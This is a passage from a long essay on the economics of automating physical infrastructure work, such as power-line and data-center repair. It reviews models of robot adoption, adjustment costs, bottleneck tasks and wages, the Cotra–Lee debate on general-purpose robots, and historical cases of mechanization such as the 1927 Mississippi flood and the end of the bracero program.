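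These replies are weaker for physical infrastructure than for human work in general. Few customers would pay extra for a transformer because a person had repaired it. Tabarrok's readers also doubted that engines were equally superior to horses at everything, since horses can feed themselves, heal, and find their own way, yet engines still replaced them. Tabarrok says he would worry if robotics advanced greatly while AI intelligence stagnated, because machines would then be closer substitutes for people. His case relies on machines being relatively bad at physical work, so it gives little reason to expect repair crews to keep their jobs if robots become good at it.

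His point about technology holds up better, because a crew with better tools gets more done. A follow-up comment under *Learning (more) from horse employment history* gives a small model of when that is enough. Total output is

*Y* = *A*ₕ*L*^α *K*ₕ^(1−α) + *A*ᵣ*K*ᵣ.

The first term is what *L* people produce with equipment *K*ₕ, and the second is what robots *K*ᵣ produce alone. *A*ₕ and *A*ᵣ measure how good the technology is for people and for robots. Investors invest wherever they earn more, so better robots draw investment away from the equipment people use. Wages hold steady only if *A*ₕ grows at least (1 − α) times as fast as *A*ᵣ. Economists usually take 1 − α to be about a third, so if robots improve by 9 percent a year, the technology people work with has to improve by 3 percent. If it improves by only 1 or 2 percent while robots improve by 10 percent or more, wages eventually fall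 below what people need to live on.

### Why a firm might keep workers who cost more than robots

The argument so far assumes that a firm can use a new robot as soon as it pays for one. In practice, robots take time and money to install. Fornino and Manera (2022), in *Automation and the Future of Work*, show that this delay and expense can keep people employed even where robots have every other advantage. Their example is Tesla, which tried to increase Model 3 production through radical automation, fell behind, and hired thousands of workers to catch up. Elon Musk tweeted that "Humans are underrated" and admitted that the company had automated too much.

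They deliberately give robots the best of it. A robot can do everything a worker does in the task, and for less money. In the two-period model from their 2020 working paper, a firm's output is

*Q* = *z* × (Γ*L* + (1 − Γ)*uR*)^θ.

*L* is the number of workers, *R* the number of robots, and *u* the share of the robots that the firm switches on. Demand for the product moves *z* up and down. One robot always replaces (1 − Γ)/Γ workers, however many of each the firm already has, which is what economists mean by perfect substitutes. Because θ is below 1, each extra worker or robot adds less than the one before. With a wage of *w* and a running cost of *m* per robot, every robot that replaces workers saves

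Ω = *w*(1 − Γ)/Γ − *m*,

and this is above zero by assumption.

In the first period, the firm decides how many robots to have in the second, before it knows what demand will be. Each new robot costs *p*. The firm also pays an adjustment cost of (ψ/2)(*R*₁ − *R*₀)² to change its stock from *R*₀ to *R*₁, so doubling the change quadruples this cost. In the second period, the firm can't install more robots, but it can hire workers immediately. If demand is weak, it leaves some robots off. If demand is moderate, it runs all of them and hires nobody. If demand is strong, it runs all of them and hires workers to meet the remaining demand.

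The firm adds robots until

*p* + ψ(*R*₁ − *R*₀) = β × (expected profit from one more robot),

where β discounts future money. An extra robot earns Ω when the firm would otherwise be hiring workers and nothing when it would stand idle. A robot that is needed only on the busiest days may therefore never repay its cost, even though it beats a worker on each of those days.

This result requires both uncertain demand and adjustment costs. If the firm knew its demand in advance and could install robots at no extra cost, it would employ no one, provided the robots cost less than they saved. It would also employ no one if it could rent robots as needed.

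The same holds when the model runs indefinitely. The number of robots a firm wants then never exceeds

*R*ₘₐₓ = (Ω/(ρ + δ) − *p*)/(δψ),

where δ is the rate at which robots wear out and ρ is the discount rate. This limit exists even if robots are free, because the firm still has to pay to install replacements. If adjustment costs are high enough, some human work survives at any robot price, but in simulations it comes in short bursts when demand jumps.

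### What the model predicts for US factories

Fornino and Manera fitted the model to 13 US manufacturing sectors. They matched the number of robots per worker in 2014, then chose the adjustment cost so that the fall in robot prices relative to wages between 2010 and 2014 would produce the actual increase in robot use. Firms had responded only weakly to lower prices, so the cost had to be large. In the car industry it came to 3.3 times the robot's purchase price. Separate data on spot-welding robots show a similar ratio. In 2014 the robot itself cost about $33,000, and everything else, including engineering, programming, safety barriers and sensors, cost about $100,000.

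They then changed one factor at a time by 70 percent and calculated the effect on total manufacturing employment.

| Change of 70 percent | Fall in employment |
|---|---|
| Lower purchase price of robots | 0.11% |
| Lower adjustment costs | about 1% |
| Lower productivity of workers relative to robots | about 20% |

In the model, wages fall as robots spread, which saves some jobs. Several changes together have a much larger effect than the sum of their separate effects, because firms respond more to a lower robot price when robots are also easier to install.

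In the published version, Fornino and Manera estimate that one more robot per thousand workers lowers employment by 0.01 to 0.12 percent, depending on why firms bought it. They consider this consistent with other research, though in the working paper they use Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's estimate of 0.2 percent for comparison.

The weak point is the estimate of the adjustment cost. Firms may have bought few robots between 2010 and 2014 because the robots of the time couldn't do most of the work. The model rules this out by treating robots and workers as perfect substitutes, although a lower productivity for robots can capture part of it. The fitted adjustment cost may therefore partly reflect what robots couldn't do. If so, the small effect of lower robot prices may not apply to robots that can do much more. The data also cover only industrial robot arms.

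### An application to storm repair

Fornino and Manera don't discuss power lines, but storm repair resembles the problem they study because the need for work peaks suddenly and unpredictably. In an invented example, a human line crew costs $3,000 a day, and a set of robots that does the same work costs $150,000 a year, however often the utility uses it. If the utility uses the robots 250 days a year, they cost $600 a day, a fifth of the cost of the human crew.

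Suppose the utility needs 10 crews on an ordinary day and 50 on the ten days a year that follow a storm. Robots are cheaper for the 10 ordinary crews. The other 40 are needed only ten days a year, and a robot crew used that rarely would cost $15,000 per day of work, so the utility hires people instead. Robots are cheaper only for work that comes up on more than 50 days a year.

If robots account for a quarter of the $150,000, about the same share as for the spot-welders, halving the robots' price lowers that threshold from 50 days to 44. Halving all the other costs instead lowers it to 31, and doubling the robots' speed lowers it to 25, but people keep the storm work in all three cases.

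Unlike comparative advantage, flexible labor does leave the grid partly dependent on people. If the human crews disappeared, the utility would have 10 crews' worth of robots for a job that needs 50, and repairs after a storm would take five times as long. More robots would solve the problem, but installing them takes time.

However, trained line workers need an income between storms, which they now earn by doing routine repairs. If robots take over those repairs, the utility may have to keep a crew on the payroll all year just to have it for ten days of storm work. At $3,000 a day for 250 days, the crew would cost $750,000, five times as much as the robots. Automating routine repairs could then make it worthwhile to automate storm repairs too, unless line workers have other jobs they can leave at short notice.

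Fornino and Manera find a similar effect when they add costs for hiring and firing. In a simulation where robot prices drop to zero and wages don't change, easy hiring limits job losses to 80 percent, while costly hiring leads to almost full automation.

### Robots that can move between jobs

Most of the adjustment cost in the spot-welding data comes from fitting a robot to one site. A general-purpose robot that could drive to a damaged line and learn the repair from instructions would avoid much of that cost. A contractor could rent the same robots to warehouses on ordinary days and to utilities after storms. If the rent was $600 a day, the utility would have no reason to call a human crew. Fornino and Manera's firms employ nobody in this kind of rental market. The robots might also be more flexible than people, since copying the software for a new skill takes much less time than an apprenticeship.

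The rent for robots would probably rise after a storm, because every utility in the region would want them at once and their usual customers would have to go without. But human crews would become cheaper only if the rent rose above $3,000 a day, five times the ordinary rate. At that price, many warehouses might give up their robots for a few days. The robots would still have to reach the damage in time and be safe to use near high voltage.

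Fornino and Manera suggest that people may always be more flexible than machines at handling varied tasks in a complex environment, but they leave this for future work. Their model instead covers how quickly a firm can change the number of robots it has, and mobile robots would remove most of the human advantage there. People might still be better at improvising when a production line breaks down, but that depends on what robots can do rather than on how firms hire.

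## The case that falling robot costs end the human role

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo assumes that machines will eventually be able to do every kind of work, including physical work, at some finite cost, which the hiring models leave open. He also assumes that the stock of machines will grow without limit. He concludes that firms will use machines for all the work that growth depends on, because a growing economy needs more of it than people can supply.

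### Why growth puts machines on repair

In Restrepo's model, the amount of each kind of work is

*X* = *L* + *Q*/α.

*L* is the work people do, *Q* is the machine capacity that firms assign to the task, and α is the capacity it takes to replace one unit of human work. For the two-hour repair that takes a robot five hours, α is 2.5. If no machine can do the work, α is infinite. Restrepo calls the capacity "compute", but for physical work he includes energy and assumes that the computers can control machinery. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, a podcast about his paper, the economists Benzell and Fradkin suggest thinking of this capacity simply as robots.

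Total output depends on how much of each kind of work is done. Restrepo assumes constant returns to scale, so doubling the amount of every kind of work doubles output.

Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if output can't grow forever unless the amount of that work also grows forever or the value of one more unit of it rises without limit. His likely examples include producing energy, delivering goods and maintaining the economy's infrastructure. Other work is supplementary, which means the economy can keep growing while the amount of that work stays fixed and its price stays moderate. Hospitality, crafts, customer support and academic economics may be supplementary. He offers both lists only as illustrations.

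Fradkin says the word "bottleneck" confused people at the conference where the paper was presented, because they were using it to mean a step that machines can't do. In Restrepo's sense, grid repair is a bottleneck whether people or machines do it. In Jones and Tonetti's weak-links model, every task would be a bottleneck.

Suppose machines do everything except repair, and a fixed number of people do the repairs. As firms add machines, all the other work expands and repair doesn't, so one more repair becomes increasingly valuable compared with one more unit of anything else. Eventually it becomes profitable to move some machines to repair, even if they are very bad at it. A high α delays this but can't prevent it, as long as α is finite and the stock of machines keeps growing.

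This also answers the argument from comparative advantage. People may still be relatively better at repair without doing all of it. Restrepo points out that in Ricardo's example of two countries and two goods, only one country has to specialize, and the other produces both goods if it is large enough. Machines are in the position of the large country, so they would do repair as well as other work.

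People can therefore keep working on a bottleneck task without being needed for it. Fortune (2026) described Restrepo's future as one that leaves humans the less important jobs, but his model also allows human crews to repair power lines beside robots. The crews would add to the number of repairs, but the economy would keep growing if they stopped working.

### What the repair workers earn

The most a person can earn follows from the cost rule for a single repair. If the person needs *h* hours and the robot needs *m* hours at *r* an hour, the firm will pay the person at most

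*w* = *r* × *m*/*h* = *r* × α.

If an hour of the technician's work saves 2.5 hours of robot time (α = 2.5) and robot time costs $20 an hour, firms will pay her at most $50 an hour. Halving the price of robot time halves that limit. She can earn the most in the task with the highest α, where each hour of her work saves the most robot time. Firms keep people in a supplementary job if their wages are below the limit.

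In the whole economy, the price of robot time depends on what else the robots could be doing. For example, suppose output is √(*B* × *R*), where *B* is building work and *R* is the number of repairs. Machines use one unit of capacity for each unit of building and four for each repair. Each of 100 people can do one repair and nothing else.

| Machine capacity | Output | Pay per repair | Repairs done by people | Output if people stopped |
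|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.50 | 100% | 25 |
| 400 | 200 | 1.00 | 100% | 100 |
| 4,000 | 1,100 | 1.00 | 18% | 1,000 |
| 40,000 | 10,100 | 1.00 | 2% | 10,000 |

Until capacity reaches 400, machines are more useful in building than in repair, and pay rises as firms add them. At 400, one more repair is worth exactly as much as the four units of building a machine could do instead. From then on, firms add machines to both tasks and pay stays at 1.00. Output grows another 50-fold, while workers' share of it falls from half to 1 percent.

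The last column is the reason for Restrepo's title. If half of us stopped working today, he writes, the economy would collapse, but in the future he describes nobody would miss us. The column assumes, as his model does, that all capacity is interchangeable, so machines can switch from building to repair immediately. In reality, a chip in a data center can't do physical repairs. If none of the machines could switch, output in the first two rows would drop to zero, since nobody would be doing repairs. Output in the last two rows would barely change, because machines already do most repairs there.

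Restrepo distinguishes two ways the economy could reach this point. If machine capacity is scarce, firms automate each task gradually and pay changes smoothly. If know-how is scarce, pay can fall suddenly. Suppose robots learn to do repairs only when capacity has already reached 4,000. Just before that, output is 632 and a repair pays 3.16. Just after, output is 1,100 and a repair pays 1.00. Repair crews lose about two-thirds of their income as soon as the economy no longer depends on their work.

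### Scarce land and wages below subsistence

Restrepo expects workers as a group to earn at least as much as they did before AGI. If they didn't, he argues, some of them could withdraw to a zone without AGI and produce what they used to. He concedes that this fails if they need something scarce, such as land, because they would have to compete with machines for it. In *Discussion*, the published response to his paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) add that his comparison starts from an economy with no automation, and that going from today's partial automation to full automation might leave workers worse off.

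Matthew Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, makes scarcity the center of his argument. He writes output as

*Y* = *A* × *L*^a × *K*^b × *W*^c, with a + b + c = 1.

*A* is technology, *K* is equipment and *W* is land. *L* counts people and AI workers together, since he assumes AGI can do any job a person can, including physical jobs. Investment can increase *L* and *K* but not *W*. If *L* and *K* increase by the same factor, wages are multiplied by that factor raised to the power −c.

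If land has an exponent of 0.1, a tenfold increase in workers and equipment lowers wages by 21 percent, and a thousandfold increase halves them. Better technology can make up for this, and Barnett thinks it may do so for many years after AGI. But he doesn't think technology can improve forever. Productivity growth of just 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per worker by about 10^129, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

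When all workers are human, wages can't stay below subsistence for long, because people starve and labor becomes scarce again. AI workers remove this floor if, like the 10-watt worker in the debate over comparative advantage, they run on less energy than a person. Barnett puts the chance of wages falling below subsistence at 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100. He expects people to live on investments, welfare or charity instead of wages, and is broadly optimistic about that.

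In *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell argued that economic theory alone can't determine whether wages will rise or fall. Suppose a robot can do a worker's job for a kilowatt-hour of electricity. Trammell argued that, with constant returns to scale, the kilowatt-hour becomes very valuable because of what it can now produce. The owner of the power plant gets rich, and the worker's pay need not fall.

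Trammell says wages would fall reliably only if robots were near-perfect substitutes for people and returns decreased as the economy grew. He thinks land and other natural resources do little to decrease returns for now, because only a small share of output pays for them. With an exponent of 0.02 instead of 0.1, the thousandfold increase in Barnett's formula would lower wages by 13 percent instead of by half. Wages can also fall if investors move equipment from human workers to robots, as in the small model from the horse debate. In a review of research on full automation, Trammell and Korinek likewise conclude that wages could rise or fall.

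Barnett replied in the comments that Trammell's conditions were almost exactly his own. They disagree mainly about how likely those conditions are. Trammell's point about resources is strong for the near future, but he limits it to an economy not too different from today's. An economy with a thousand times as many workers would be very different. Barnett's estimate of 1 in 3 within 20 years looks hard to justify from land scarcity alone. It relies more on his other suggestion, that AI workers might multiply much faster than railroads, factories and other equipment.

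Either outcome eventually removes people from infrastructure work. If pay for line repair fell below what a person needs to live on, only people with other income could take the job, and many of them would probably not want to climb poles at night.

### Cotra's reasons for ten years

Restrepo's result does not include a timeline. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI might arrive within five years and is more likely than not to arrive within ten. She expects firms to automate physical and mental work in parallel while AI systems become much more intelligent.

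Cotra expects physical automation to follow the pattern of language models. Programmers first automated arithmetic, chess and some kinds of search, using a different method for each. Then training on a very broad range of text produced systems that could write code, hold a conversation and answer history questions, with these abilities arriving at around the same time. Factory robots resemble the early single-purpose programs. Self-driving cars are more general but still only drive. She thinks that general-purpose robots trained on a broad range of physical tasks will learn to do most of the remaining work, including mining, building power plants and repairing other robots.

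General-purpose robots would weaken Lee's argument about scattered human jobs. Clara Collier, who moderated Cotra and Lee's debate, asked who would bother to automate the thousands of companies far up the supply chain. Perhaps nobody would if each job needed its own machine. But a general-purpose robot developed for warehouses and chip factories might be able to do many of those jobs without being designed for them.

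Cotra thinks today's humanoid robots do so little mainly because their control systems are poor, and expects better AI to fix that. Lee thinks the bodies are a serious problem too. Human hands are full of touch sensors, and a robot that breaks down after a week isn't economical however good its AI is. Even with a perfect prototype, he expects that reaching 100 million or a billion affordable robots would take 10 to 20 years.

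Cotra mentioned that perhaps 10,000 humanoids are produced a year and asked whether Lee would extrapolate if output doubled annually. Ten years of doubling from that level would produce about 10 million robots in total, and reaching 100 million would take 13 to 14 years. So even with annual doubling, her ten-year forecast holds only if about 10 million humanoids, together with specialized machines, are enough. Her forecast also includes a route without humanoids, in which superintelligent systems direct laboratory research toward tiny self-replicating machines. Lee considers such rapid invention less likely than she does.

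Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the technology works. AI companies don't sell into a heavily regulated consumer market, and they already automate their own research as aggressively as they can. She says that if a supplier is slow, AI companies can try to take over that part of the supply chain. Her argument is most convincing for data centers and chip design. An AI company can build a power plant beside its data center, but a regional grid belongs to utilities that answer to regulators, and buying it would take a long time if it were possible at all.

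### Saved wages or faster output

Lee isn't sure that automating a chip factory would be very profitable. The owner would save several thousand salaries, but Lee asked where the big gain would come from if workers aren't what limits production.

Cotra answered that the owner could build more factories. AI companies already want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can supply, and she expects demand to grow faster than TSMC can expand. Collier added that American efforts to build chip factories keep running into a shortage of trained people. Robots that could do the work would make expansion easier, even if each factory ran no faster.

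Avoiding a delay caused by a staff shortage can be worth far more than saving wages. Consider a hypothetical factory that sells $10 billion of chips a year and has 3,000 employees who cost $150,000 each. Replacing all of them with free robots would save $450 million a year, or 4.5 percent of sales. If a lack of trained staff delayed a second factory by a year, and that factory would have earned $4 billion in that time, avoiding the delay would be worth almost nine years of the first factory's wages.

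Lee agreed that more factories would be profitable but questioned whether robots would remove the delay, because the bottleneck may be expertise that nobody has written down. He also assumed that chip makers have already automated most routine tasks, leaving people to fix machines when they fail. If so, robots that carry wafers well would do little to help expansion compared with robots that can diagnose faulty machines.

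The argument about output can also favor people. Suppose a broken pump costs a data center $1,000 an hour in lost computing. The robot, which takes five hours at $10 an hour, then costs $5,050 per repair including the lost computing, while the technician, who takes two hours at $40 an hour, costs $2,080. If the robot is already in the building and the technician has to drive for three hours, the robot is cheaper, because her repair then costs $5,200. Firms that care about speed will buy robots where robots are faster or people are far away, and will pay people well everywhere else.

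### Robots that build robots

The largest gains from faster output would come from automating robot production. In *The Industrial Explosion*, a 2025 research note from Forethought, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe a feedback loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. They expect the economic and military incentives to start this loop to be enormous.

In the first stage, AI systems watch manual workers through cameras and tell them how to do their jobs better. Davidson and Hadshar roughly estimate that this stage would raise physical output tenfold: twofold from better individual work, threefold from better-run firms and twofold from office workers moving to manual jobs. They think firms will turn to robots once human labor can't raise output much further. People keep the tasks where their comparative advantage is strongest, until robots are better at everything.

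Davidson and Hadshar estimate how quickly robots could double their own number once people are no longer involved. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked around the clock, at twice the average worker's productivity, would do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it cost $100,000 to make, it would pay for itself in five months. New factories are expensive and slow to build, which raises the estimated doubling time to between one and two years, but cheap AI labor might bring it back to a year or less.

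They put more weight on a second estimate. US manufacturing produces about 48 cents of value a year for each dollar of its buildings and equipment, so it could reproduce itself in about two years if it made nothing else. AI management could perhaps shorten that to one year. Elsewhere in the note they settle on "a few years". The most recent doubling of the world's robot stock took six years.

The number of robots would grow faster as robots became easier to make. If the cost of a robot halves with every three doublings of the stock, which matches the pace of learning in the wider economy, each set of three doublings takes half as long as the one before. If the stock initially doubled in one year, it would grow 10,000-fold in less than six years.

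Davidson and Hadshar call their note rough, and they warn that some other kind of equipment might delay the process if its cost fell more slowly. A bigger limitation here is that their estimates start from the point when robots can do all the physical work, so they aren't evidence about whether robots will ever reach that point. If a robot factory still needed people for a few steps, its growth would depend on finding more people for those steps, as in the weak-links models. The estimates do show how much money someone could make by automating them.

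### Can machines do every repair at a finite cost?

The other side doubts Restrepo's first premise, that α, the computing power needed to replace human work, is finite for every task. He defends it mainly for social work, arguing that an AI therapist may lack a human touch but that enough computing power could make up for it with a perfect memory and round-the-clock availability. This argument is hard to apply to repair, because more computing doesn't help a robot plug in a cable if its hand can't feel the connector.

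Davidson and Hadshar argue more convincingly that the human body is a physical system that can do these tasks, and that it would be surprising if evolution had reached the limit of what is possible. Lee, who also expects a solution eventually, compares the problem to building a bird. Airplanes outperform birds in many respects, but nobody knows how to make a machine with a bird's energy efficiency that can land on a branch. The existence of the human hand makes a finite α likely in the very long run, though we can infer little from it about the cost of the first machine that could match the hand.

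Thompson and colleagues show that Restrepo's premise is stronger than it needs to be, because growth can continue without limit as long as machines can do some set of tasks that is sufficient for growth. Machines might never replace athletes, for example, because people want to watch other people compete, but growth could continue anyway. If repairing power lines is a bottleneck, however, machines have to be able to do it for growth to continue without limit.

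*Some Simple Economics of AGI* raises a different objection, that people will have to check the machines' work. If firms deploy AI labor faster than people can verify it, some of the apparent output will be fake and will damage the equipment it was meant to improve. A bad weld or a poorly tightened connector can pass for a good repair until it fails months later. Checking could therefore keep some people in maintenance after robots have taken over the repairs. But tests and sensors already do part of the checking, and in Restrepo's terms inspection is another task with its own α.

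His second premise concerns growth, but his historical figures cover only computing power, which rose about a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007 and has risen by about the same factor since. For physical work, the stock that has to grow also includes robots and the energy to run them. Thompson and colleagues object that even computing power may not keep growing as it did, and that Restrepo takes its growth as given instead of asking what it would cost.

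If machine capacity grows more slowly, machines could take decades to start doing repairs. In the earlier example, they start when their capacity reaches 100 times α, which is 400. If a repair took 400 units of capacity instead of four, they would start at 40,000. Thompson and colleagues report that microprocessor performance per dollar improved by 48 percent a year from 1994 to 2004 and by 8 percent a year from 2008 to 2013. If machine capacity grew by 48 percent a year, the increase from 400 to 40,000 would take 12 years. At 8 percent, it would take 60.

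Fradkin doubts that a long-run limit is a useful guide to the next hundred years. Benzell sees a better than 90 percent chance that labor's share of income falls a great deal within a century of AGI. He sees less than a 10 percent chance that it drops below 1 percent, because he thinks some services, such as certain religious rites, need a human by definition.

The wait would shrink if α itself fell. Thompson and colleagues note that between 2014 and 2023, better algorithms improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in computing power would have, while better hardware contributed a factor of 45. A similar improvement in robot control would lower α quickly wherever poor control is the problem, which Cotra thinks is usually the case, but it would help much less where the problem is durability, such as a robot hand that wears out after a week.

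## Whether cheap labor holds back machines

The cost rule depends on wages as well as robot prices, so low wages can keep people in a job even while robots get cheaper. If AI puts many office workers out of work and they compete for manual jobs, pay for those jobs could fall, leaving less reason to automate them.

Economic historians have argued for more than sixty years about whether cheap labor holds back machines. In *American and British Technology in the Nineteenth Century* (1962), H. J. Habakkuk argued that American manufacturers adopted labor-saving machines sooner than British ones because labor was scarcer and more expensive in America, where land was plentiful. Robert Allen used similar reasoning in *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* (2009) to explain why industrialization began in Britain. British wages were high and coal was cheap, so machines that saved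 labor and burned coal paid for themselves there first.

Jane Humphries and Benjamin Schneider collected earnings records and concluded that British hand spinners earned very little before spinning machines arrived. If they are right, high wages can't be the reason inventors mechanized spinning, though Allen disputed their criticism. Morgan Kelly, Joel Mokyr and Cormac Ó Gráda objected that British workers were better fed and more skilled than French ones, and so got more done. An employer who pays 50 percent more to people who do 50 percent more work has the same cost per finished job, and no extra reason to buy a machine.

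Britain and France differed in too many ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of wages. Better evidence comes from the United States, where workers suddenly left or arrived in some places while similar places saw little change.

### When the workers left

In the early twentieth century, white landowners in the Mississippi Delta grew cotton with low-paid Black workers and sharecroppers. Few bought tractors, even though a tractor cut the labor needed for planting and cultivation by about 30 percent compared with mules. *When the Levee Breaks* (Hornbeck and Naidu 2013) describes two likely reasons. Labor was cheap, partly because landowners used laws and the threat of violence to stop workers from leaving. And no machine in use there could pick cotton, so landowners needed a large workforce at harvest time and hired it by the year. With those workers already on the farm in spring, a tractor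 saved little money. The lack of a machine for picking may therefore have kept landowners from mechanizing planting and cultivation.

In 1927 the Mississippi broke through its levees in 145 places and flooded 26,000 square miles. The Red Cross housed many Black families in camps that local landowners effectively controlled, where guards beat people who tried to leave. Many families went to Chicago and other northern cities as soon as they could.

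Hornbeck and Naidu followed 163 counties in four states from 1900 to 1970, comparing those flooded in 1927 with unflooded ones in the same state that had looked similar before the flood. By 1930, the Black share of the population had fallen about 14 percent further in flooded counties. White workers moved in and the total population hardly changed, but landowners lost their cheapest labor.

Landowners mechanized slowly. In 1930 the value of farm equipment in flooded counties was about what it would have been without the flood. By 1940 it was 46 to 81 percent higher, depending on how the comparison adjusts for geography, and by 1970 it was two to three times as high. Landowners rebuilt their stock of mules first, so the new equipment wasn't just replacing what the water had destroyed. Counties along other large Southern rivers, which didn't flood, showed no similar change.

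The landowners fought to keep their workers. The price of their land didn't jump when the workers left, so buyers evidently didn't expect mechanized farms to be much more profitable. Hornbeck and Naidu found that losing cheap labor leads to mechanization, but they had no wage data for individual counties, so they couldn't estimate how large a wage increase would have had the same effect.

California's tomato farms mechanized in only a few years, while farms in the Delta took more than a decade. From 1942 to 1964, agreements with Mexico brought farm workers called braceros to the United States for six weeks to six months at a time, almost half a million a year at the program's peak. The Kennedy administration believed that braceros held down the pay of American farm workers, so it made braceros more expensive to hire from 1962. The Johnson administration ended the program on the last day of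 1964.

Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2017), in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, calculated how much wages should have risen after the braceros left a state where they had made up 30 percent of seasonal farm labor. Wages should have risen by about 12 percent if farmers changed nothing else, and by about 3 percent if they could buy more of the equipment they already used. If farmers could also switch to a technology that needs fewer workers, wages need not have risen at all, because each farm that switched would free workers for the others.

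They then compared 46 states by how heavily each had relied on Mexican workers in 1955. Farm wages rose no faster in the states that lost the most workers, and the estimates are precise enough to rule out both the 12 percent and 3 percent increases. American farm workers didn't gain jobs either.

Tomatoes show why. Growers could already buy a harvesting machine that roughly doubled the amount each worker picked, but few did while braceros were available. *Contradictory Impacts*, an article from The Henry Ford, a history museum in Michigan, reports that 25 machines picked about half a percent of California's tomato crop in 1961. The machine share was still only 20 percent in 1965, the first season without the bracero program, but it reached 70 percent in 1966 and 95 percent by 1968 (de la Peña 2013). Ohio, where almost no braceros had worked, had no such jump.

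Growers replaced the tomato pickers with machines without any visible surge in pay. As in Restrepo's model, the cost of using the machine limited what growers would pay a person, and they switched once the cheaper workers were gone. So we shouldn't expect repair wages to rise sharply before robots take over repair work. If a suitable robot is already on sale, a modest shortage of technicians could be enough to prompt the switch.

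### Where no machine was ready

Growers could switch so quickly because the harvester already existed, along with a tougher tomato that could survive it. Clemens and colleagues write that harvesters had been available since the late 1950s, but a history from UC Davis, whose researchers developed the machine, dates the breakthrough to around 1963, when growers feared losing 80 percent of their cheap pickers. If the university's account is right, the threat of a shortage also helped get the machine finished.

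Most of the other crops that braceros picked had no such machine. Clemens and colleagues tracked the output of nine crops after the program ended. Output of tomatoes and cotton, which farmers could harvest by machine, declined a little and recovered. Sugar beet output, where machines could do only part of the work, fell further and for longer. Of the six crops without a labor-saving alternative, which included lettuce, strawberries and asparagus, five had large and lasting declines.

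This half of the result is more worrying for infrastructure. A farmer who can't find people to pick lettuce can plant something else or leave the field empty, but a utility that can't find line crews has to outbid other employers for them or leave lines unrepaired. In the short run, it can't automate the work instead if nobody makes a robot that can do the job.

Cheap labor may also stop anyone from developing the machine. Martin (2024) writes in *Can U.S. Farm Workers Be Replaced by Machines?* that research on labor-saving farm machinery shrank in the 1970s as the supply of farm workers grew. His publisher, the Center for Immigration Studies, favors lower immigration and so has an interest in this conclusion. Martin also names a second cause, lawsuits against the use of public money to develop machines that would eliminate farm workers' jobs. But *Innovations for a Shrinking Agricultural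 Workforce*, published in the agricultural economics magazine Choices, dates the suit over the tomato harvester to 1979, too late to explain a decline that ran through the decade.

If low wages stop research on a machine as well as purchases of it, the machine never gets cheaper, and people could keep the job indefinitely. This risk is especially high for farm machines because each crop needs its own. The tomato harvester was too rough even for tomatoes that growers meant to sell fresh, so low wages for strawberry pickers could eliminate the entire market for a strawberry machine. The risk is lower for general-purpose robots. A company that sells most of its robots to warehouses would keep improving their hands and control systems even if grid repair paid poorly. But low pay could still discourage equipping and training those robots for high-voltage work.

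### When cheap workers arrived

Immigration in the 1980s and 1990s increased the supply of less-skilled workers much faster in some American cities than in others. *Immigration, Skill Mix, and Capital Skill Complementarity* (Lewis, 2011) used this difference to study plants that made equipment and metal products. In the cities where less-skilled labor grew faster, plants adopted significantly less machinery per unit of output.

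His earlier working paper, *Immigration, skill mix, and the choice of technique*, used detailed surveys of manufacturing technology from 1988 and 1993. Comparable plants in the same narrow industry used less automation where less-skilled workers were more plentiful. Between the two surveys, plants in areas where the less-skilled workforce grew faster automated more slowly and even gave up some of the automation they had.

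A job that machines have taken over can therefore go back to people, but reversing automation takes a larger fall in wages than postponing it. Before a firm buys a robot, it compares the robot's full cost with a worker's pay. Once it owns the robot, it can't recover the purchase and installation costs, so switching the robot off saves only the running costs. Suppose a robot costs $20 per repair, of which $5 is for power and upkeep. If a technician costs $15 per repair, the firm won't buy the robot. But if it already owns the robot, it will retire it early only if the technician costs less than $5. At $15, it will go back to her only when the robot wears out.

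Cheap labor doesn't discourage every kind of machine. In *People and Machines*, Lafortune, Lewis and Tessada (2026) studied immigration and manufacturing in US counties between 1860 and 1930, using literacy to separate high-skill from low-skill workers. Before about 1890, factory equipment complemented both groups, especially low-skill workers, so owners had more reason to buy equipment when they could hire more people who couldn't read. After that, equipment shifted toward complementing workers who could read.

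The simple machines in Lee's forecast still need people around them, like the equipment in the early factories, so cheap labor would make them a better investment. A robot that carries out a whole repair is more like the tomato harvester. A fall in manual wages could speed up the first kind of automation and slow the second, leaving an economy with a great deal of machinery and many people looking after it.

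### Why the worst-paid tasks may go last

Low wages protect some tasks more than others. Over the past few decades, software, computerized equipment and industrial robots have mostly replaced people in the middle of the pay scale. One explanation, from the economist David Autor, is that many manual jobs are hard to automate because they rely on skills people can't put into words. Another, from Acemoglu and Loebbing's *Automation and Polarization* (2022), is that firms automated the middle because that was most profitable, while workers at the bottom were paid too little to be worth replacing.

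Their model ranks tasks by complexity and workers by skill. Skilled workers are better at every task, and their advantage grows with complexity. Firms can also use machines, which are more productive at some tasks than at others. The cost rule determines who or what does each task, but wages now depend on which tasks machines already do.

A hypothetical data center illustrates the model's predictions. Its machines can change four air filters or test four batteries in an hour, but need ten hours to diagnose a broken chiller.

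| Task | Worker's hourly cost | Done per hour by worker | Cost per job, worker | Cost per job, machine at $16 an hour | Cost per job, machine at $8 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing a filter | $18 | 6 | $3 | $4 | $2 |
| Testing a battery | $36 | 6 | $6 | $4 | $2 |
| Diagnosing a chiller | $60 | 1 | $60 | $160 | $80 |

The machines cost $16 an hour and are as good at changing filters as at testing batteries. The firm uses them only for the batteries, because the people who change filters cost half as much as the battery testers. If a higher minimum wage raised the cost of a filter worker to $27 an hour, each filter would cost $4.50 to change and the firm would switch to machines. Acemoglu and Loebbing derive this result for minimum wages, under a condition about which workers the firm still employs. They also derive a similar result for a shortage of low-skilled workers.

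Workers who used to test batteries have to move up to harder tasks or down to simpler ones. In the model, the workers closest to the newly automated tasks lose the most relative to everyone else. Average pay still rises, but Acemoglu and Loebbing point out that this follows from simplifying assumptions, such as that the price of machines stays the same no matter how many are bought.

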